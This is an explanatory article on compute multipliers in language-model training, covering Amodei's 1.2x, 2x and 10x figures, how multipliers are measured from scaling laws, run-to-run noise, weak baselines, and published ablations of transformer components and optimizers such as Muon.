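# Compute multipliers: how large the efficiency gains from algorithmic progress in machine learning are

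## What a compute multiplier is and where the figures 1.2x, 2x and 10x come from

A compute multiplier is the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to train a machine-learning model to a given level of performance. A method that needs half the computation has a multiplier of 2, usually written 2x. Researchers apply the measure to new architectures (the layout of the network), better optimizers (the rule that adjusts the network during training) and cleaner training text, among other changes. Academic papers often call it the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. AI systems have improved partly because developers used more computation and partly because they used it more efficiently, and the multiplier lets researchers compare the two on one scale.

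### Training compute, loss and the scaling law

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. During training the network receives text in small pieces, called tokens, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts each next token a little better. All of this is arithmetic. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, they commonly use an approximation:

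C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Loss is a model's average prediction error on held-out text, which it did not see in training. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, but the minimum on real text is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) set this minimum at 1.9 when fitting curves to its own training runs, and worked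 with the part of the loss above it, called the reducible loss.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts loss from training compute. A common form is

L(C) = E + A / C^α

where E is the floor and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. Under this formula every doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss. If α were 0.1 (a value chosen only for illustration), doubling the compute would remove about 7% of it, and ten times the compute would remove about 21%. Progress along the curve is predictable, and it gets expensive quickly.

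A new method has a scaling curve of its own. To find its multiplier, one picks a loss, reads off how much compute each method needs to reach it, and divides:

compute multiplier = C(old method) / C(new method), at equal loss

Ho and colleagues use the same convention in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), where an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function f(C), where training with the new method on C/f(C) of compute matches training with the old one on C. This lets the multiplier vary with the amount of compute, in which case a single quoted number is the value of f at one point. If f is constant, the new curve is the old one shifted left by a fixed distance on a logarithmic compute axis, which people in the field call "shifting the curve".

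A very small improvement in loss is easier to judge when converted into compute. For example, *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) changed how a transformer represents the positions of tokens. In models of 217 million parameters, the change lowered the loss by 0.0066 on average over three pairs of runs. At the paper's largest model size, 2.5 billion parameters, the standard method needed 3.4% more compute to match the new one, a multiplier of 1.034.

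### Amodei's three sizes

The figures 1.2x, 2x and 10x come from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei explained scaling laws with illustrative round numbers, in which a model that costs $1M to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10M model 40% and a $100M model 60%. A 2x compute multiplier would then cut the cost of the 40% result from $10M to $5M, and of the 60% result from $100M to $50M.

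He also wrote that every frontier AI company (one that trains models near the limit of current ability) "regularly discovers many" such gains: "frequently" small ones of about 1.2x, "sometimes" medium-sized ones of about 2x, and "every once in a while" very large ones of about 10x. His claim covered several competing companies, and he had direct knowledge of at least one.

Amodei's statement is an insider's summary, without data or a list of innovations. He did not say how many gains he meant by "many", over what period they occurred, or how much compute the companies used when they measured them. The amount of compute matters a lot if a multiplier found in small test runs shrinks or grows in a large one. He also did not name the metric. The coding percentages were part of his illustration, and the companies could equally have been comparing losses. The choice of metric can change the multiplier,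 since a method may help a model more with code than with ordinary prose. Researchers calculate gains from task scores as well as from loss. For example, Davidson and colleagues used benchmarks, which are standardized sets of test tasks, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

Amodei gave these figures in an essay arguing for export controls on chips, which is a reason for some caution about them. Part of his case was that the low training cost reported by the Chinese company DeepSeek followed an ordinary trend, and frequent efficiency gains at every leading company support that argument. That is no reason to think he made the figures up, but he did not present them as measurements. He also called the scaling-curve analysis "a bit oversimplified", because models have different strengths and a single curve averages over them.

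Amodei measures gains in dollars, while most papers count FLOP, which makes his figures harder to compare with published ones. He counts as a multiplier any idea that lowers the cost of a result, including "simply a way of running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware". Suppose engineers rewrite their software so that chips which had reached 30% of their top speed now reach 45%. The training run does the same arithmetic in two thirds of the time, which is a 1.5x gain in dollars but no gain in FLOP. Some of the gains Amodei had in mind may therefore look smaller, or vanish, in a paper that counts operations. A method that removes operations but leaves the chips waiting for data can instead show a larger gain in FLOP than in dollars. Amodei adds that new generations of hardware have "the same effect" on the curve, but companies buy new hardware rather than discover it, so his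 three figures probably leave it out. He also treats reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, separately, as a new thing to scale.

A multiplier compares the new method with a training run that usually never takes place, because companies that find a 2x gain seldom train last year's model at half the price. According to Amodei, they put the whole saving into a better model and tend to spend more than before, so training budgets can rise even when multipliers are large.

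Later disclosures from Anthropic confirm that people there think in these terms, but don't give the sizes. In a video for investors in November 2026, the co-founder Tom Brown explained that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers accumulate. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) reported his explanation from a transcript by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Infobae also described a slide, said to come from the same presentation, with a line for Anthropic's "pretraining compute multiplier" on code between July 2024 and October 2026. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, on large collections of text.) The vertical axis is logarithmic and has no numbers, so outsiders can't read the size of the multiplier from it, and a footnote describes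 the position of the points as approximate and illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote made the chart meaningless. A former Anthropic employee replied that the wording was standard legal language and that people should take the chart seriously. Anthropic did not comment, and one website could not independently confirm where the slide came from.

The silence is deliberate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic redacted parts of the findings, and METR said the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement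 printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. For the same reasons, leading companies are unlikely to publish lists of their multipliers. Outsiders can compare Amodei's three sizes with published experiments, but published methods are not a fair sample of what companies know, because a company has the most reason to keep its best methods secret.

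### Comparing sizes on a logarithmic scale

It is easy to misjudge how much more a 10x gain is worth than a 1.2x gain. Going by the compute saved, 2x saves 50% and 10x saves 90%, and the larger gain looks less than twice as good. Going by the excess over 1, a 10x gain (an excess of 9) looks 45 times as good as a 1.2x gain (an excess of 0.2). Neither comparison is right, because gains multiply. Two separate 2x gains, if neither interferes with the other, make 4x, and a third makes 8x. What one wants to know is how many gains of one size it takes to match a gain of another, and for that one divides their logarithms:

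log 10 / log 1.2 ≈ 12.6  and  log 10 / log 2 ≈ 3.3

One 10x gain equals about 12.6 successive gains of 1.2x, or 3.3 of 2x, and one 2x gain equals about 3.8 of 1.2x. On Amodei's invented cost curve, each tenfold increase in spending raises the share of coding tasks solved by 20 percentage points, so one can calculate how much each multiplier adds at a fixed budget.

| Multiplier | Compute needed for the old result | Number of such gains that make 10x | Extra coding tasks solved at a fixed budget, on Amodei's illustrative curve |
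|---|---|---|---|
| 1.034x (the *LeRoPE* example) | 97% | 69 | 0.3 points |
| 1.2x | 83% | 12.6 | 1.6 points |
| 2x | 50% | 3.3 | 6 points |
| 10x | 10% | 1 | 20 points |

On this scale, the gap between small and very large gains looks smaller. If a company finds more than about 13 gains of 1.2x for every gain of 10x, and the small ones combine without loss, the small ones contribute more to its total progress. Amodei's statement leaves open which size contributes most, because "frequently" and "every once in a while" could describe a ratio of 5 to 1 or 50 to 1.

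### Multipliers, yearly rates and prices

A compute multiplier describes one change. Much of the public discussion is about two other quantities, and Amodei's essay discusses all three in one paragraph, which has probably made them easier to confuse.

A yearly rate of progress combines every improvement that a field adopts in twelve months. Amodei cites a rate of about 1.68x a year from a paper his team published in 2020, when he was at OpenAI, and guesses that by 2025 the rate was perhaps 4x. The older figure matches Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found that efficiency in training image-recognition networks doubled every 16 months, a yearly gain of 2^(12/16), or about 1.68x. At 4x a year, a year's progress could consist of two 2x gains or between seven and eight 1.2x gains, and a single 10x gain would equal about twenty months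 of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language models gained about 22,000x in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, which equals about 14 doublings or 55 gains of 1.2x.

Rates of this kind compare results of the same quality. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* paraphrased Amodei's guess as a yearly drop of about 4x in the cost of training AI models. That is correct for a model no better than last year's, but the newest models have not become cheaper to train, and the same article says overall spending on training keeps rising.

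The price of using a finished model is a separate measure from the compute needed to train it. Amodei notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price per request for developers. This 10x matches his largest multiplier, but it is a ratio of prices. Better training does help lower the price, because a smaller and cheaper model can then do the work of a larger one, but the price also depends on the seller's profit margin, competition, and how efficiently the company runs the model. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic said its model Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% against Opus 5, and attributed this to "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency". That isn't enough to work out how much compute either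 model took to train.

In its share offering, Anthropic reports that what it calls compute efficiency rose more than fourfold between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. As Infobae points out, this figure measures revenue per unit of compute, though it is easily mistaken for a compute multiplier. Revenue per unit of compute can rise because customers pay more or buy more, with no change in how the company trains its models.

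## How the multiplier of a single change is measured

To calculate a multiplier, researchers need to know how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the new method's loss. This is hard to measure directly, because matching a given loss exactly would take many training runs. Researchers therefore train the old method, the baseline, at several sizes, fit a scaling law to the results, and use the fitted curve to estimate the compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* set out this procedure in 2023 for cases where the baseline has been trained at three or more sizes.

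### From a loss to a multiplier

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer does this now. Reflection AI makes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and Beam is its first. For each proposed change, its researchers work through these steps:

1. Train the baseline at several sizes, keeping the number of tokens per parameter constant, and record the loss of each finished model on held-out text.
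2. Fit the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the results. This is the scaling law from the previous section in other letters: b is negative, and c is the floor.
3. Train a model that includes the change, with compute C, and record its loss L.
4. Solve the baseline's curve for the compute at which the baseline would reach L.
5. Divide that compute by C.

In one line:

compute multiplier = (1 / C) × ((L − c) / a)^(1/b)

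The baseline runs take the most compute, but researchers can reuse one set for every change they test. Repeating steps 3 to 5 at each model size gives a series of multipliers, which shows whether the gain persists as models grow. Researchers can instead fit a second curve to the changed models and compare it with the baseline curve. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) did this, fitting the floor on the baseline and reusing it for the other designs so that there were fewer unknowns to estimate from a handful of runs.

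The curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small modern transformers can serve as a worked example. In their fit, the loss at a training compute of C FLOP exceeds a floor of 1.9 by 86.2 × C^−0.093. Their largest models had 29 million parameters and were trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND approximation, so using the curve at 10¹⁸ FLOP extrapolates it a little.

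At 10¹⁸ FLOP the baseline has a reducible loss of 1.83 and a total loss of 3.73. Suppose that a changed model, trained with the same compute, ends at 3.61. Its reducible loss is 1.71, and the baseline would get there at

C = (1.71 / 86.2)^(1/−0.093) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The change therefore has a multiplier of 2. The same arithmetic in the other direction gives the loss one should expect from each of Amodei's three sizes, and from a gain of 5%:

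| Multiplier at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Total loss | Drop in loss | Drop as a share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (baseline) | 3.726 | – | – |
| 1.05x | 3.718 | 0.008 | 0.5% |
| 1.2x | 3.695 | 0.031 | 1.7% |
| 2x | 3.612 | 0.114 | 6.2% |
| 10x | 3.374 | 0.352 | 19% |

When both models use the same compute, the formula reduces to

compute multiplier = (baseline's reducible loss / new reducible loss)^(1/0.093)

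Multipliers are hard to measure mainly because the exponent 1/0.093 is large, about 10.8. A 1% error in the measured reducible loss becomes an error of about 11% in the multiplier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that the scaling exponent is small in many language-model experiments, so other laboratories face a similar amplification of error.

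Researchers can't rely on another team's scaling curve to convert a drop in loss into a compute gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare their exponent of 0.093 with one of 0.154 from an earlier study that used different data and a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Under the steeper curve, a 6.2% drop in reducible loss would equal a compute gain of only 1.5x. The conversion also depends on the position on the curve. A 0.01 drop in loss is equivalent to about 6% more compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP and about 15% more at 10²² FLOP, if the curve holds that far, which can't be taken for granted. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating a scaling law as a local description of the range in which researchers fitted it.

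### Noise between identical runs

Two runs of the same code usually end at slightly different losses because they use different random seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the model's starting values and often also the order of the training text. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.0027 in loss for a model of 50 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens. Almost all of this variation came from the seed, and very little from the limited size of the test set. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) estimated a standard deviation of 0.0036 for its small models, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reported 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model with only 200 million tokens of training data.

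On the curve of Gundlach and colleagues at 10¹⁸ FLOP, these deviations correspond to differences of roughly 1.6%, 2% and 5% in compute. The conversion is approximate because each team had its own data and curve. Comparing one changed run with one baseline run combines the noise of both, so the uncertainty is about 1.4 times as large. For the two smaller deviations, a difference would have to reach about 5% or 6% in compute to be two standard deviations from zero.

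This agrees well with a rule of thumb from Reflection AI, which found that a change had to move compute efficiency by more than 5%, up or down, to stand out from the noise of training seeds and sampling. Under that rule, the 1.034x of *LeRoPE* would have counted as noise. A gain of 1.2x, the smallest of Amodei's three sizes, lowers the loss by 0.031 in the example. That is more than eight times the run-to-run deviation of 0.0036, so a careful test can easily detect it. Such a test would miss most gains of 1.03x, although ten of them would make 1.34x if they combined fully. Any count of discoveries by size is therefore likely to miss many of the smallest.

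Repeating runs is the obvious remedy, and *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* shows how much it helps. With a single run of each configuration, the paper's indirect estimate of the noise was 0.0102, nearly three times its later estimate from repeated runs. The experiment switched several changes on and off in combination, so every run counted towards every comparison. With two seeds, the margin was ±0.0043 for 15 simultaneous comparisons, or about 2.5% in compute on the example curve.

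Few developers can afford to repeat large training runs, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring the variation among the last saved copies of the model from a single run instead. Developers seldom report repeats of any kind. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found four that stated more than one training run. These counts are approximate because language models were used to classify the reports.

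Single runs can also make useless changes look like improvements. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an independent study with 693 runs of unchanged code, which estimated that a one-seed check on a training-speed benchmark would count about one useless change in seven as an improvement. A team that tests more ideas and keeps the winners will also keep more changes that won by luck. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the baseline with three seeds to estimate the noise in its average benchmark score. Six of the modifications they tested beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, but only two remained after a correction for the number of tests.

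### Testing on a ladder of sizes

Reflection AI's series of model sizes, which it calls a ladder, runs from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the parameters that a model uses for each token). The final model, Beam, has 23 billion active parameters and 501 billion in total. Every step keeps the same network proportions and the same ratio of training tokens to active parameters. At a constant ratio, compute grows with the square of the number of active parameters, so a 6-billion run takes about 400 times as much compute as a 300-million run, and a 23-billion run would take about 15 times as much as the 6-billion run.

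Reflection AI found "little signal" in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. It gives no data to support this, and the threshold probably depends on the kind of change, but the finding raises doubts about published measurements. The largest models of Gundlach and colleagues are about 17 times smaller than the threshold, and academic groups can rarely train models much larger than a billion parameters.

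A gain in a small model may also disappear in a larger one. One of the two modifications that passed Zhao and colleagues' stricter test at 1.2 billion parameters could not complete training at 3 billion, where all three runs broke down at about the same point. The researchers used the same training settings for every design, and they acknowledge that the modification might have trained successfully with others. Other multipliers grow with compute, so a small test understates them.

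Reflection AI accepts a change only if it reliably saves compute across the ladder without making training less stable or lowering scores on other tests. It applied this standard to changes in the training recipe, data mixture and number formats. Its researchers occasionally bundled many proposals and trained the next size up with all of them. If the result matched the projection, the bundle became the new baseline. Testing the changes together catches those that interfere with one another and rechecks gains that may have been luck. Because each new baseline replaces the last, a 1.1x gain found late in such a project is measured against a better method than a 1.1x gain found early.

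Tests on small models also need to account for data repetition. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, and it went through the code about 2.3 times on average. A small model trained on far fewer tokens could draw them all from the same collection without repeating any. This would make a strict filter that discards most of the text look better than it is, because the small model would still have enough good text to avoid repetition. Reflection AI therefore shrank the collection for each model size in proportion to the number of training tokens, so that every model repeated each source about as often as the final one would.

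The loss of Beam's base model matched the ladder's prediction across four orders of magnitude in compute. This is good evidence for the final recipe's curve but weaker evidence for the individual multipliers, because Reflection AI would have had to train a second 23-billion-parameter model without a given change to check its multiplier at full size.

### Weak baselines and unfinished runs

A multiplier can be large because the new method is good or because the old one was badly set up. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined this problem for AdamW, the standard optimizer, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Several papers had compared new optimizers with an AdamW baseline that used settings from the GPT-3 recipe. By changing just one of these settings, the learning rate (how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step), Wen and colleagues sped up the training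 of a 100-million-parameter model by up to 2x. A new optimizer that was no better than AdamW could therefore have appeared up to 2x faster than this baseline just because its learning rate was better tuned.

Methods can need different settings, so giving both the same ones doesn't make the comparison fair. Wen and colleagues found that one optimizer, Lion, worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, against about 0.1 for AdamW. They therefore tuned each optimizer separately, varying one setting at a time and keeping a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change helped. No optimizer got beyond 1.4x against the tuned baseline. Zhao and colleagues did not tune each modification, so their results may understate the gains from designs that need their own settings. Published comparisons more often overstate the new method's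 gain, because its inventors have more reason to tune it than to tune its rival.

Researchers should also compare methods only after training has finished, because a method that is ahead halfway through may finish behind. Most recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross during that phase, sometimes more than once. The measured gain also depends on which curves are used. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with a version without four later improvements, the fitted scaling curves gave a gain of 1.33x, while the training curves of individual models gave 2.7x.

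Many developers make no clean comparison. Of 73 claims of novelty in the reports that Türkoğlu examined, 19 had a test that added or removed the new part while keeping model size, data and number of tokens the same. Another 20 had a comparison that also changed other things, and 34 had no comparison. As he notes, an untested claim may still be true, but nobody can calculate a multiplier from it.

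A speedup measured in tokens overstates the compute multiplier if the new method does more arithmetic per token. Wen and colleagues calculate their speedups from the number of tokens each optimizer needs, but the better optimizers do more arithmetic per step, under 10% more in a good implementation. A method that reduces the tokens needed by a factor of 1.2 but does 10% more arithmetic per token has a compute multiplier of about 1.09.

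### Other tokenizers, other data

Loss per token can't be meaningfully compared between models with different tokenizers. If a tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, the model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token rises even if it predicts the text as a whole equally well. The usual solution is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Reflection AI reports its losses this way, as bits per byte.

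Changes to the training data raise a different problem. A model does better on held-out text that resembles its training data, so a new dataset can lower the loss on one kind of text and raise it on another. Gundlach and colleagues left datasets out of their experiments partly because loss depends on the text used to measure it. Reflection AI kept its test sets fixed, removed overlapping text from the training data, and fitted a separate baseline curve for each test set, so the same change has different multipliers on web text and code. When the company compared filters for English web text, code and scientific text served as controls. It expected little change on them, so a large gain would have suggested that something else differed between the runs.

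### When loss and ability part ways

A lower loss is often, but not always, a good proxy for how well a model performs the tasks people want it to do. Wen and colleagues found that scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, rose closely in line with the fall in loss for models of up to half a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues found cases where loss was a poor guide to benchmark scores. They replaced part of the attention mechanism, which a transformer uses to weigh earlier tokens against each other, with a variant called sigmoid attention. The loss rose by 2.4%, and the average score on twelve benchmarks fell by 16 percentage points, from about 48% to 32%. Another design, which changed the connections between layers, raised the loss by 13% but lowered the score by only 6 points.

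Zhao and colleagues describe the sigmoid model as near the baseline by loss, but the difference in compute was large. On the curve of Gundlach and colleagues, at the roughly 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP of these runs, a loss 2.4% higher corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.5, so a developer who converted losses into compute would have rejected the change anyway. The ranking is harder to explain, because the sigmoid model was clearly the better of the two by loss but clearly the worse by benchmark score. Zhao and colleagues saw this mismatch mainly in changes to the output of attention, and they do not conclude that loss is unreliable in general.

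*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* points out that benchmark scores often stay flat over a range of compute or even fall as models grow. When they do, a simple curve fitted to the scores gives a poor estimate of how much compute the baseline would need. For most single changes, it is more practical to calculate the multiplier from loss and use benchmarks as a check, as Reflection AI does.

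### Targets that the baseline never reaches

The formula works only if the new model's loss is above the baseline's fitted floor. As the loss approaches the floor, the multiplier grows without limit. On the curve in the example, a change that halved the reducible loss would have a multiplier of about 1,700, and one that brought the loss down to 1.9 would have no multiplier, because no amount of compute would bring the baseline's loss that low. The floor is an estimate, and Gundlach and colleagues list published values between 1.68 and 2.01 for broadly similar text. The choice of value made little difference to the exponents they fitted, but their models' losses were far above the floor, and the choice would matter much more close to it.

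A baseline can also stop improving well above any theoretical floor, for instance on a benchmark where it never does better than guessing. The new method is then clearly better, but one can't say by what factor. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of single components by choosing a target loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant reached. Their modern transformer needs only about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach that loss, so those multipliers describe very weak models. They apply to stronger models only if the gain does not change with compute.

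## Changes to model components and optimizers

Developers have replaced most parts of the transformer since its invention in 2017, and Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute several of the replacements save. In experiments called ablations, they took a modern transformer, put older parts back one at a time, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The model was tiny, with 3.6 million parameters, and it trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. They tried at least three learning rates for each version, each about 1.8 times the last.

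### What the individual parts contribute

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. It multiplies the token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) by one matrix, applies an activation function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Without the activation function, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one. GeLU, the older choice, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. SwiGLU adds a third matrix, whose output scales each of the other numbers. SwiGLU's compute multiplier over GeLU was 1.17x, after accounting for the extra parameters.

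Attention by itself does not account for word order, so the model needs another way to represent position. The original transformer added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, instead rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so the result depends on how far apart two tokens are. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.44x efficiency gain over the sine and cosine pattern. They used sequences of only 128 tokens and expect the gain to vary with the length of the text.

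Normalization rescales the numbers passing through the network so that they don't grow or shrink too much from layer to layer. The original transformer normalized after each block, but modern ones usually normalize the input to each block, which makes training more stable. Moving the normalization gave a 1.87x efficiency gain, the largest among these components. Switching from LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the numbers and divides by their spread, to RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction, gave only 1.09x.

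A learning-rate schedule sets how the learning rate rises at the start of training and falls later. Three common schedules differed by less than 5% in the compute they needed, too little to pass Reflection AI's test for a real effect.

The last comparison was between optimizers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. Adam also divides by the usual size of that parameter's gradients, so parameters with small gradients still move. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, had a multiplier of 1.67x over SGD and almost no advantage over plain Adam. The 1.67x figure is fragile because part of it may reflect how hard SGD is to tune. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD with a batch size above 128. (The batch is the amount of text the model processes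 before each adjustment.) They also cite work by Srećković and colleagues in which the gap between SGD and Adam became very small with the right settings.

### A second set of tests in larger models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested some of the same components in scaled-down versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used a compact model of about 50 million parameters and a "full" one of about 110 million, and trained every version for 50,000 steps. They calculated the multiplier by dividing the baseline's 50,000 steps by the number of steps the changed model needed to reach the same loss.

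They also tried two ways to make attention more efficient. An attention layer makes several sets of comparisons between tokens in parallel, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of the data across these sets. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier tokens.

| Change | Gundlach and colleagues, 3.6M parameters | Sanderson and colleagues, 50M | Sanderson and colleagues, 110M |
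|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17x | – | – |
| Rotary positions | 1.44x | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Normalizing before instead of after each block | 1.87x | – | – |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09x | – | – |
| Adding LayerNorm | – | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67x | – | – |
| Multi-query attention | – | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | – | 0.52x | 0.96x |

For rotary encoding, the 1.44x of Gundlach and colleagues lies between the two measurements of Sanderson and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues point out a disagreement with a third figure, 1.7x, which Sanderson and colleagues derived from older publications. That figure is the ratio of the 110 million parameters in BERT, an older Google model, to the 65 million in the first rotary model, which did about as well on language tasks with the same number of training steps. This compares two whole models, so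 it is weaker evidence than either experiment. A 2021 test by Biderman and colleagues, which Gundlach and colleagues also cite, found a gain of only 10% to 30%. Sequence length probably explains some of the spread, and so does the baseline, since GPT-2's original design learns its position vectors during training instead of using sine and cosine values.

The normalization figures of 1.84x and 1.87x come from different comparisons, so their similarity does not confirm either one. Sanderson and colleagues added layer normalization to a baseline that had none of the tested changes. Gundlach and colleagues used normalization in every version and changed only its placement or formula.

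Sanderson and colleagues call rotary encoding and layer normalization "compute-independent" because they help at every scale. Both helped at both model sizes, but the amount by which each multiplier exceeded 1 fell by half or more between the compact and the full model. These results therefore give little reason to expect the same multiplier in a model a thousand times larger.

Some of their other results contradict each other. In the full model, the baseline ended with a loss of 3.542. Sparse attention ended well below that, at 3.418, and multi-query attention slightly below it, at 3.535. By their definition, a model that beats the baseline's final loss has a multiplier of at least 1, yet they list 0.96x and 0.93x for these two. Counting steps also leaves out the arithmetic that sparse attention saves within each step.

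Their test of FlashAttention shows roughly how noisy the measurements are. FlashAttention changes how the chip carries out attention but not the mathematics, so its multiplier in FLOP should be 1. In the compact model they measured 1.06x, so small differences between these multipliers mean very little.

### The dispute over faster optimizers

Optimizers are the best-studied case of inflated claims. Wen and colleagues list ten optimizers with claimed speedups over AdamW. The claimed speedup was 2x for eight of them, 3x for one, and 1.4x for SOAP.

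The most prominent of the ten is Muon. AdamW scales the step of each parameter separately, whereas Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. It keeps a running average M of recent gradients, which one can factor as

M = P Σ Qᵀ

where P and Q only set directions and Σ stretches by a different amount along each direction. Muon drops Σ and uses PQᵀ as its step. It therefore moves as far along directions in which the gradient is weak as along those in which it is strong. A few matrix multiplications give a good approximation to PQᵀ, so the extra arithmetic is small. *Dion* (2025) discusses a theoretical estimate of 0.5% for a training run the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, but points out that existing software repeats some of the work on many chips. SOAP and an older optimizer, Shampoo, also work on whole matrices.

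Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, reported in 2025 that Muon was consistently 2x as efficient as AdamW in models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, according to Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. A separate paper, *Muon* (2025), found almost the same gain, with Muon needing 48% to 52% of AdamW's FLOP. That paper rescaled Muon's steps so that settings could carry over from AdamW, which doesn't establish that the settings were good for either optimizer.

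A setting that suits the baseline poorly can exaggerate a new optimizer's advantage. *AdaMuon* (2025) introduced a variant of Muon whose advantage over AdamW was particularly large in the biggest GPT-2 model at one learning rate. AdamW was unstable at that rate, and its loss repeatedly jumped. A developer who saw this would lower the learning rate before considering a new optimizer.

Wen and colleagues, whose careful tuning removed most of the claimed speedups, also found that the remaining speedups were smaller in larger models. Matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3x as fast as AdamW in models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1x as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon no longer improved benchmark scores, averaging 67.0 over ten benchmarks compared with 67.2 for AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion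 parameters, which suggests that it would not help a company training frontier models.

Qiu and colleagues dispute the decline. They suspected that the settings had been poorly chosen for larger models, because a full search at those sizes takes too much compute. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly at 190 million parameters, then derived rules for changing the learning rate with width and depth so that each step would alter every layer's output by about the same amount. They also reduced the weight decay in proportion to width. Under these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept an advantage near 1.4x up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the settings constant instead, the advantage quickly vanished. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's advantage fell below 1.1x at the largest size.

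Wen and colleagues did, however, adjust their settings for model size, by fitting a curve to the best settings in 12 smaller configurations and extending it to 1.2 billion parameters. For AdamW they checked the prediction against a full search, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. Qiu and colleagues' explanation therefore holds only if the same method worked for AdamW but failed for Muon. This is possible, since Muon's best settings change differently with model size. The error would not need to be large, because at a scaling exponent of 0.05, the lowest estimate that Qiu and colleagues cite, the whole difference between 1.1x and 1.4x is about 1% of the loss.

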